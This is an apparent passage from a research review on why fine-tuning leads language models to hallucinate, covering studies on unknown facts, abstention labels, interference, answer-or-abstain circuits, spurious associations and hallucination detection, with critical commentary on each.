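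## Does fine-tuning teach false content or the habit of answering?

Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about an obscure person's birthday with a date that never appeared in pre-training. The model might learn the date, or it might learn to answer such questions with a date whether or not it has any information about the person. Learning a false date produces one factual error, but a habit of answering could produce errors about thousands of other people, even if every date in the training set is correct. The unsupported responses in human-written dialogues could have either effect.

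### Training on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions with answers from Wikidata. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pre-training.

They first sorted the facts by whether the model already knew them. To test this, they put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples.

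| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right in all ten prompts | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right in some prompts | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the correct answer, so this fact was classed as unknown. The sorting seems sound, since no fine-tuned model in the comparison of the categories got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

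Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size and varied the share of unknown facts from 0% to 100%. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate validation questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and accuracy on the test questions was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple equation fits the results well:

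accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

By the equation, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points if they make up half of the training examples. Accuracy with that mixture fell by 4.2 points between the peak and the end of training, from 43.0% to 38.8%, but the equation was fitted partly to this run.

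The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end. With only highly known facts in training, it barely changed (98.7% to 98.4%).

Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of facts that were not in the training set. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are can lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model learns a habit of giving answers without a basis in what it knows. But a model with this habit should still answer correctly when it knows the fact. The habit should affect questions the model cannot answer, making it guess instead of saying "I don't know". This test could not detect such a change because the model answered every question, both when its accuracy peaked and at the end of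 training.

In a further experiment, Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a way to decline by replacing the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 34% of all test questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% right and 61% wrong when it was trained on real answers. The new labels removed about two-thirds of the errors and about a ninth of the correct answers.

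### How unfamiliar examples set the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why labels for unfamiliar questions have so much influence. When a model has learned nothing in pre-training that connects a question to its answer, it can still lower the training penalty by learning which answers unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best guess that ignores the content of the question is

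P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ −log P(answer)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples. As in pre-training, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions in which the answers occur. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, giving each a probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 per question. Spreading the probability evenly over A to D costs 1.39. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will make the same guess when it meets an unfamiliar question in use.

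They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They measured a question's familiarity by the probability the model assigned to the right answer before fine-tuning. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the unfamiliar questions all had the answer B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the correct letter.

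Kang and colleagues compared three sets of fine-tuning labels on TriviaQA. When every training question was labeled with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model instead declined more often as test questions became less familiar. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and the model's replies did not depend on familiarity either. The model learns when to decline from which questions are labeled "I don't know", so adding refusals without regard to familiarity is not enough.

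The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave two models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned the first model −3 points and the second 0. Guessing was therefore never worse than abstaining for the first model, but was better for the second only above 60% confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring incentives, although the scores here were training rewards, not benchmark results.

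The method also worked on longer texts. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts the score of a response, to give low scores to unfamiliar content. They then used it to train Llama 2 to write biographies. The share of true facts was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the new one. For plots of films and books, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. In one example, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and its owner for the television series *Sam and Friends*, while the model trained with the new reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

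### Lost facts in newer models

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced PaLM's loss of known facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies of long answers and instruction data that also found more hallucinations after fine-tuning on unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference, where learning a new fact damages the stored version of a similar one. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and in some runs updated only part of the model. Attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and store many of the facts.

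| Layers trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

The attention-only model was trained on the same unknown questions and answers, but it learned almost none of the answers and kept most of its old facts. Training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge was therefore not enough to make it lose old facts, and the model also had to learn the new ones.

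Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate versions replaced one or two pieces of the assembled names with random characters. Similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented and the real places before fine-tuning.

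| Form of the invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts after 10,000 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the fall was 39 points for name-like places and no more than 4 for random identifiers. A simple lack of storage capacity does not explain this difference, because the model learned all the facts in both cases. In the paper's simplified model of memory, one step of training on a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question as follows:

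change in score = learning rate × (match with the new answer) × (overlap between the two names)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the model's score for "Greece" as the location of Milan, and the model answers wrongly once that score exceeds the score for "Italy". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that learning new facts makes their answers more likely even in unrelated contexts. The wrong answer repeats content from a training example, but that example may be true.

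Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of answering cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of names, since the model answered the same number of unfamiliar questions in both cases. This argument is not conclusive, because a model could learn to answer any question about a "Loc_" identifier without changing how it treats ordinary names. They also measured the loss of known facts rather than how often the model abstained. Their results are a better explanation than a habit of answering for what Gekhman and colleagues observed, but they do not contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model could not answer.

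Self-distillation can also prevent most of the interference. It penalizes the model during training for moving its word probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, lowered accuracy on held-out facts only from 82.0% to 79.5%. Training sets in which half the facts are new to the model therefore probably exaggerate the problem.

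### Choosing between answering and abstaining

If fine-tuning changes a model's readiness to answer, some part of the model should control that choice. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for it with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many separate features. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete, film or other named entity as one it can recall facts about. Changing these features altered how often the chat version of the model refused to answer, even though the researchers had found them in the base version. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposes an existing mechanism. On this view, the model can already tell known names from unknown ones after pre-training, and fine-tuning teaches it to use that distinction to decide whether to answer.

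Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that decide between answering and abstaining in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a model's preference just before it produced its first word:

margin = (highest score of a word that begins an answer) − (highest score of a word that begins a refusal)

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign matched the model's actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

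To find the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, with a penalty that favored first open gates and then closed ones. The circuit consists of the components whose gates went against this penalty. The median circuit contained 5.2% of all components. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones.

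The researchers then strengthened each group of components up to threefold.

| Intervention | Wrongly abstains | Wrongly answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen components that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen components that promote abstaining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both interventions reduced one kind of mistake but added about as many of the other. They changed how often the models answered without improving the models' ability to distinguish questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

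Removing the components that promote abstaining switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. Removing the components that promote answering also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions switching to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. Those components apparently also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small classifier that read the circuit's activity made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did. Many of the models' errors therefore came from failing to use information the circuit contained. The study covers only questions that have no answer, either in the world or in the supplied text, not ordinary facts that a model has failed to learn. It also covers only models that had already been fine-tuned. Measuring the margin in one model before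 and after fine-tuning would show whether the training data had changed it.

### Habits tied to the wording of a question

Fine-tuning can teach habits much narrower than a general readiness to answer. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several to the training data of Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Llama 3.1. In about 250 of the training examples, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

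Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining with different data. The false denials became less common when they removed some of the 250 examples or added questions about real inventors with proper answers. Every retrained model still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Tülu 3 had learned to deny inventions when a question had a particular form, and it could not have copied the errors from the original examples, which were true.

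In a second case, Tülu 3 writes Python code and sometimes invents the output, because it cannot run the code. One mathematics dataset in the mix often uses LaTeX, a typesetting notation, in its questions, and 65% of its answers use the Python library sympy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content, the use of sympy rose by 50% and accuracy fell.

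Fine-tuning on true content can also lead a model to make false claims, when it applies that content to the wrong subject. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 examples teach it about its own identity, but it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

Similar failures occur in commercial models. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. An automated search for unjustified contradictions found them in 52% of the final prompts for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search kept the prompts that were best at producing contradictions, so these figures do not estimate how often users see the problem. The training data of these models is not public, so outside researchers cannot trace the failures to particular examples.

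### Learning from their own false statements

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) provide the most direct evidence that models learn false content. They used reinforcement learning to train six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families to answer factual questions. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. If the reasoning placed Mount Everest in Arizona but the answer was correct, training made the whole text more likely, including the false statement. GPT-4.1-mini classified 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning as containing a falsehood, depending on the model and dataset.

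The researchers turned false statements from rewarded responses into multiple-choice questions, each with the model's falsehood and three other plausible wrong answers. They tested the models before and after the update that rewarded the statement. After the update, the models chose their own falsehood more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. The increase was 0.17 points for falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set.

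A general habit of answering does not explain this, because the models had to choose an option in any case. In a second test, the correct option was "None of the above", and the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the false statement. Their choices did not change consistently for falsehoods from questions outside the training set, so the models had become less cautious about particular statements rather than questions in general.

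The models learned falsehoods that they corrected later in the same reasoning about as strongly as those they left uncorrected, with a gap of at most 0.18 points. They learned falsehoods more strongly on harder questions, probably because of how the training method, GRPO, weights responses. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation. If correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, a single correct response out of eight gets a weight of about 2.6. If seven are correct, each gets about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces falsehoods more strongly when they appear in a rare correct response.

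An increase of about 5 points on a multiple-choice test is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a falsehood from a list does not mean the model would produce it unprompted. But the falsehoods also became more probable as free-text answers to the original question, so the test format is unlikely to have created the effect.

### Separating the two explanations

Copied content and a habit of answering affect different questions. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest copying, but only of statements that the model itself produced and training rewarded. Kang and colleagues' results suggest a habit, because changing the labels on unfamiliar training questions changed the replies to other unfamiliar questions. The false denials in Tülu 3 also suggest a habit, though a narrow one. The facts lost in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence for a habit than they first seemed,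 because interference explains the loss better. For questions that resemble nothing in the fine-tuning set, a habit is the more likely source of error, because there is no specific false statement to copy.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could start with a model that already abstains on some questions and fine-tune three copies on the same set of questions it cannot answer. One copy would receive correct answers, another false answers, and the third "I don't know". Researchers would then test all three on reworded training questions and on unrelated questions that the original model could not answer, allowing them to abstain. If fine-tuning mainly teaches content, the copy trained on false answers should repeat them on the reworded questions but abstain on the unrelated ones as often as the original model did. If it mainly teaches the habit of answering, the copies trained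 on correct and false answers should both abstain less on the unrelated questions, by about the same amount. A third group of test questions, which the original model could answer, would separately measure how much fine-tuning interferes with existing knowledge.

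## Are false answers a sign of ignorance or of a wrong association?

If a model names the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, it may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned to connect the player with another city, and that association displaced the right answer, as in knowledge overshadowing. The rarity of a fact in the training text explains why the right answer is missing, and the singleton rate estimates how often this happens. Rarity doesn't explain why the model answers Chicago rather than Tulsa, or why it gives Chicago a high probability, but an association can explain both.

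The same error can involve both ignorance and association, but in their pure forms the two explanations predict different things.

| | The model lacks the fact | The model follows a wrong association |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Low, with the probability spread over many answers | High, with most of the probability on one answer |
| Popularity of the subject | Errors mostly concern obscure subjects | Errors also concern famous subjects, about which the model has learned a lot |
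| Activity inside the model | Differs from the activity behind correct answers | Resembles the activity behind correct answers |

### Which wrong answers models give

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared models' wrong answers with the right ones. They asked six models, including Llama 3 8B and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. They measured the popularity of a person, place or work by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and the co-occurrence of two of them by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

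These measures are related, since a popular film will also appear more often with its director. Ni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations. For each measure, they converted it and accuracy to ranks, removed from both the part that the other two measures predict, and correlated what was left. The table gives the range across models, leaving out the three Qwen2.5 models for basketball, where they answered fewer than 8% of the questions correctly.

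| Partial correlation with accuracy | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of subject and right answer | 0.08 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.09 to 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| Popularity of the right answer | −0.04 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.32 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence predicts accuracy best. This holds for songs, but for films, the film's popularity predicted accuracy almost as well, and better in two of the six models. Even the highest correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation that the other two measures leave unexplained. For basketball, the best predictor in two of the three models was the popularity of the player's birthplace. We would expect this if the models mostly answer with big cities regardless of the player, because they will be right whenever a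 player was born in one.

The next table describes the wrong answers of the five models other than ChatGPT.

| Share of wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular than the right answer | 48% to 64% | 44% to 60% | 69% to 79% |
| In more articles with the subject than the right answer | 5% to 10% | 9% to 16% | 33% to 47% |

Ni and colleagues describe the wrong answers as far from random, but they give no figures for random answers. If a model picked another director from the dataset at random, that director would be more popular than the right one roughly half the time. The figures for films and songs are close to half, and only the basketball figures are clearly higher.

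Close ties to the subject explain even fewer of the errors on films and songs. In eight of the ten combinations of model and topic, at least half of the wrong answers never appeared in a Wikipedia article with the film or song. Some of these answers may be names that the researchers couldn't find in Wikipedia, which they also counted as never appearing with the subject. ChatGPT named the right director of a film 94% of the time, and when it was wrong, it tended to name someone less prominent than the right director. The median director it wrongly named had pages in 5 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 21 for the right one.

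In basketball, ChatGPT's wrong answers had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the right answers. It named only about one distinct city for every seven or eight errors. This looks like the pattern–object heuristic, in which a model that has learned little about the player relies on an association between big cities and the phrase "was born in".

Ignorance should also make a model less confident, but Qwen2.5-14B had an average confidence of 82% on the basketball questions and got 7% of them right. Part of that high confidence comes from how Ni and colleagues measure it, by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model gives "Los" a probability of 0.3 and then "Angeles" 0.99, its measured confidence is about 0.65, but the probability it gave the whole name is only about 0.30.

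Among wrong answers about films and songs, the models' confidence was higher when the answer appeared more often with the subject. The partial correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs in ChatGPT, and between 0.14 and 0.46 in the other models. For basketball it was close to zero or slightly negative. Ni and colleagues stress that they have not shown a causal link between co-occurrence and confidence.

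### Blocking the subject's name

Counts from Wikipedia cannot show whether a model used the subject's name to produce a particular answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by intervening inside the models. The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention layers from passing information from the person's name to the words after it, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed.

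The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the blocking:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose blocking the name lowers the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.1. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.53. If the probability falls only from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01.

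Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold. They call a wrong answer above the threshold an associated hallucination, because it depends heavily on the subject's name, and a wrong answer at or below it an unassociated hallucination. Their example of an association is Barack Obama and Chicago, which they say leads a model to the right answer about where he studied and the wrong one about where he was born. But Chicago is the wrong answer to both questions, because Obama taught there and studied in other cities.

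Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The next table divides LLaMA's answers by the monthly page views of the person's Wikipedia article and omits a middle group.

| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

This pattern fits both explanations. LLaMA rarely made associated errors about obscure people, probably because it had learned too little about them to form an association. But even for the most popular people, 34 of every 48 errors were unassociated. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain most of LLaMA's errors at every level of fame, while associations seem to explain a substantial minority of its errors about famous people.

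The exact shares depend on the threshold, which is strict. A wrong answer counts as unassociated if it depends on the name less than the average correct answer does, but many correct answers must also fall below that average. The test also cannot show what the model took from the name. If a model guesses that someone with a Russian-sounding name had a father called Ivan, blocking the name will change the guess, even if the model has learned nothing about that person.

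Cheang and colleagues then compared the model's internal states and found that associated errors looked much like correct answers. In both cases, the average similarity between the states behind different answers fell to about 0.2 by layer 25 of LLaMA, because each state carried information about a different person. For unassociated errors, the similarity stayed higher, at about 0.5. These states reflected the wording of the question more than the person in it.

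Developers would like to use such states to catch errors. The next table shows how well four signals separated LLaMA's errors from its correct answers. AUROC is the chance that a signal rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
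| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree gave a similar result, with 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

Some of these results follow from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They acknowledge that information from the name flows strongly in associated errors by definition. They regard their tests of other parts of the model as independent confirmation, but if blocking the name has a large effect, corrupting the model's representation of it should too. A large divergence is also more likely when the model had put most of its probability on one answer, so the sorting tends to select confident errors. That makes it less surprising that they can't be detected from the model's confidence. The result for popularity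 is better evidence because the sorting doesn't use popularity.

Training a model to decline gave similar results. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to another 1,000. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused 33% of new questions of that kind. The study covers two small models and four kinds of personal fact, and associations may be more common in other areas.

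### Surnames that predict an answer

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly controlled the strength of an association. They studied spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data that do not hold for every individual. For example, a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, but many people with such surnames were born elsewhere.

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000 and kept the second 10,000 people for testing.

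Each surname has an assigned value for an attribute, such as a city. With probability ρ (rho), a person receives the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise a value picked at random from all K possibilities. The share of people for whom the surname gives the right value is therefore

share = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 200 cities (an invented figure), guessing a person's city from their surname is right for about 90% of people when ρ = 0.9 and 0.5% when ρ = 0. The training text contains no false statements at any value of ρ.

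Wang and colleagues asked the models about people in the training text and people absent from it, some of whom they created by changing a known person's middle name. They counted every answer about an unknown person as a hallucination. As ρ rose, these answers matched the surname's assigned value more often. Methods for detecting hallucinations, including the probability of the answer and classifiers trained on the model's internal states, worked well at ρ = 0 and much worse at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers further trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the invented people.

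They also added training examples in which the right reply to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. In the more detailed results, the models gave almost no false answers about known people, and the lost accuracy came almost entirely from unnecessary refusals. Wang and colleagues describe this as a loss of factual recall, but the models had become worse at distinguishing known people from unknown ones, probably because they relied on the surname, which both groups share, and made less use of the rest of the name.

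In another version, the researchers linked the wording of a question, rather than a surname, to the attribute it asked about. Detection and refusal again worked less well as the link became stronger. The false denials in Tülu 3 also depended on how the user phrased the question.

These errors involve both ignorance and association. The model has learned nothing about the person, but it associates the surname with an answer, and this association makes it more confident. It makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the error, because if either were absent, the model would have answered differently or less confidently.

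It is also debatable whether all these answers are errors. If ρ is 0.9 and new people follow the same pattern as the old ones, a model that answers with the city associated with the surname will be right about 90% of the time, and 90% confidence would be well calibrated. The tests measure whether a detector can distinguish remembered facts from inferences, not whether it can distinguish true answers from false ones. A user might still object to an inference presented as a fact, especially when it rests on someone's name. But the answers are factual errors, in the sense used elsewhere, only for exceptions such as a Petrov born in Lima.

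### Why confidence cannot reveal these answers

Wang and colleagues support their experiments with a proof about a much simpler learner. The learner receives points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In one region, which represents the spurious correlation, 99% of the labels follow a rule. In the rest, called the noisy region, a coin toss decides each label, so the learner can only get it right by memorising it.

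The learner uses kernel regression, which predicts a point's label from the labels of similar training points. Its confidence is the prediction's distance from zero. Where 99% of the labels are +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, while in the noisy region it is 0. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.5. The table shows the confidence of three kinds of learner after training on plenty of data.

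| Learner | Noisy region, seen in training | Noisy region, new | Rule region, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths out the noise | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.98 |
| Only memorises | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Memorises and generalises | 1 | about 0 | about 0.98 |

The first learner is not confident even about noisy points it has seen, so the detector flags them along with the new ones. The second makes detection easy but cannot predict anything new. The third is closest to a language model, which has to memorise individual facts and learn general patterns. The detector correctly flags this learner's guesses about new noisy points, but at any threshold below 0.98 it does not flag the learner's answers about new points in the rule region.

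The argument extends to neural networks through a known result that very wide networks behave like kernel regression, though real language models fit this idealisation only loosely. The proof has the same limitation as the surname experiments, because 99% of the confident answers about new points in the rule region are correct. A learner that withheld these answers would lose 99 right ones for every error it avoided. The result shows that confidence cannot be used to distinguish a well-supported inference from a memory, and that the rare exceptions to a strong rule will look just like the cases that follow it.

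### Wikipedia counts as a measure of spurious correlation

To check whether the effect occurs in existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Nobody can set ρ for real text, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They asked each question ten times, took the most frequent answer, and compared the names and terms in the question with those in the answer:

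similarity = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

They sorted the answers into five groups by this score. In the groups with higher similarity, models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently. In the two smaller models, whose internal signals the researchers could also examine, most detection methods did little better than chance in the highest-similarity group.

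When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The similarity between "computer scientist" and the wrong society is 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the right one. For Adve's name, the scores are 0.0006 and 0.0002. Wang and colleagues infer that the model relied on her profession instead of what it had learned about her.

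The similarity score measures association, but not whether the association is spurious. A high score, like a high co-occurrence count, may simply reflect a true answer. Ni and colleagues found that a high count was generally a sign of a correct answer. When Llama 3 was asked who directed a film, the median number of articles that mentioned both the film and the director it named was 11 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A detector that used this count as well as confidence had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for confidence alone.

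The two studies are compatible. A model may be confident in both right and wrong answers when they are strongly associated, so confidence doesn't distinguish between them, as Wang and colleagues found. Strongly associated answers are still right more often than weakly associated ones. The rise in confidence with similarity could therefore reflect a larger share of correct answers, and Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether their averages include only wrong ones. Their comparison for Adve is more informative because it compares the wrong and right answers to the same question, but they report it only for this example. Wikipedia is also only part of these models' training text, so an association that is weak there could be strong in the full text.

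### Errors on facts the model knows

Neither ignorance nor a wrong association fits a model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in Llama 2 7B. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts, with up to four for each kind of fact. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

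The kind of failure varied little with the subject's popularity. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of these failures into four groups by the Wikipedia page views of the subject. The number of answers that named a wrong person, place or thing was almost the same in each group, from the least to the most popular: 28, 26, 27 and 28. Each group contained about 50 failures, so the comparison cannot show whether failures are more common for obscure subjects. On that question, the paper reports a weak correlation in its main text and no significant one in its appendix.

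Popularity is also less likely to matter here because the comparison includes only facts that the model got right at least once, which excludes most facts too rare to learn. Rarity could still explain why the model lacks other facts. Calderon and colleagues found that newer models had more trouble recalling stored facts from pages with fewer views, so the weak result for Llama 2 may not hold in general. Some of the right answers in Jiang and colleagues' data may also be lucky guesses, since "mathematics" is a likely field for a historical scholar.

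To see where recall failed, the researchers converted the model's internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. At the layer where the right word ranked first most often, it did so in 78% of cases when the model answered correctly and 31% when it failed, averaged over the kinds of fact. In most failures, then, the model never retrieved the answer, while in others it seems to have retrieved the answer and lost it in later layers. The wrong word it produced often had some support from the first layers, before the model had processed the question, whereas the probability of a correct answer usually rose steeply around layer 20 of 32.

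A classifier that used these changes across layers identified failures with 88% accuracy. This seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues, who found that internal signals barely reveal associated errors. But Jiang and colleagues sorted roughly 200 failures, and 95 of them were evasive replies or irrelevant text rather than false answers. A classifier can probably recognise many of these from the first word. Jiang and colleagues also split their data at random, so the same facts and prompt wordings could appear in both the training and the test set. In addition, a failure to retrieve anything about the subject should resemble an unassociated error, which Cheang and colleagues could also detect well. Errors remain hard to detect when the model retrieves something about the subject that answers a different question.

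## Do errors persist in larger models and when abstention is rewarded?

If a model gives false answers because it lacks facts, a larger model trained on more text should give fewer of them. If it gives them because guessing is rewarded, rewarding "I don't know" instead should turn many of them into abstentions. Errors caused by wrong associations should persist more often after both changes, because these associations can make a model confident in a false answer. Removing two other suspected causes has had mixed results. Training on FaithDial's corrected examples greatly reduced unsupported responses, but debiased fine-tuning helped only with facts in the fine-tuning set.

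### Right, wrong and declined answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer without search, and their net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining costs nothing. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

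hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions, so its name is easy to misread.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. The Substack writer karozieminski gives its hallucination rate as 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions. It declined or partly answered the other 6%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 57 − 37 = 20.

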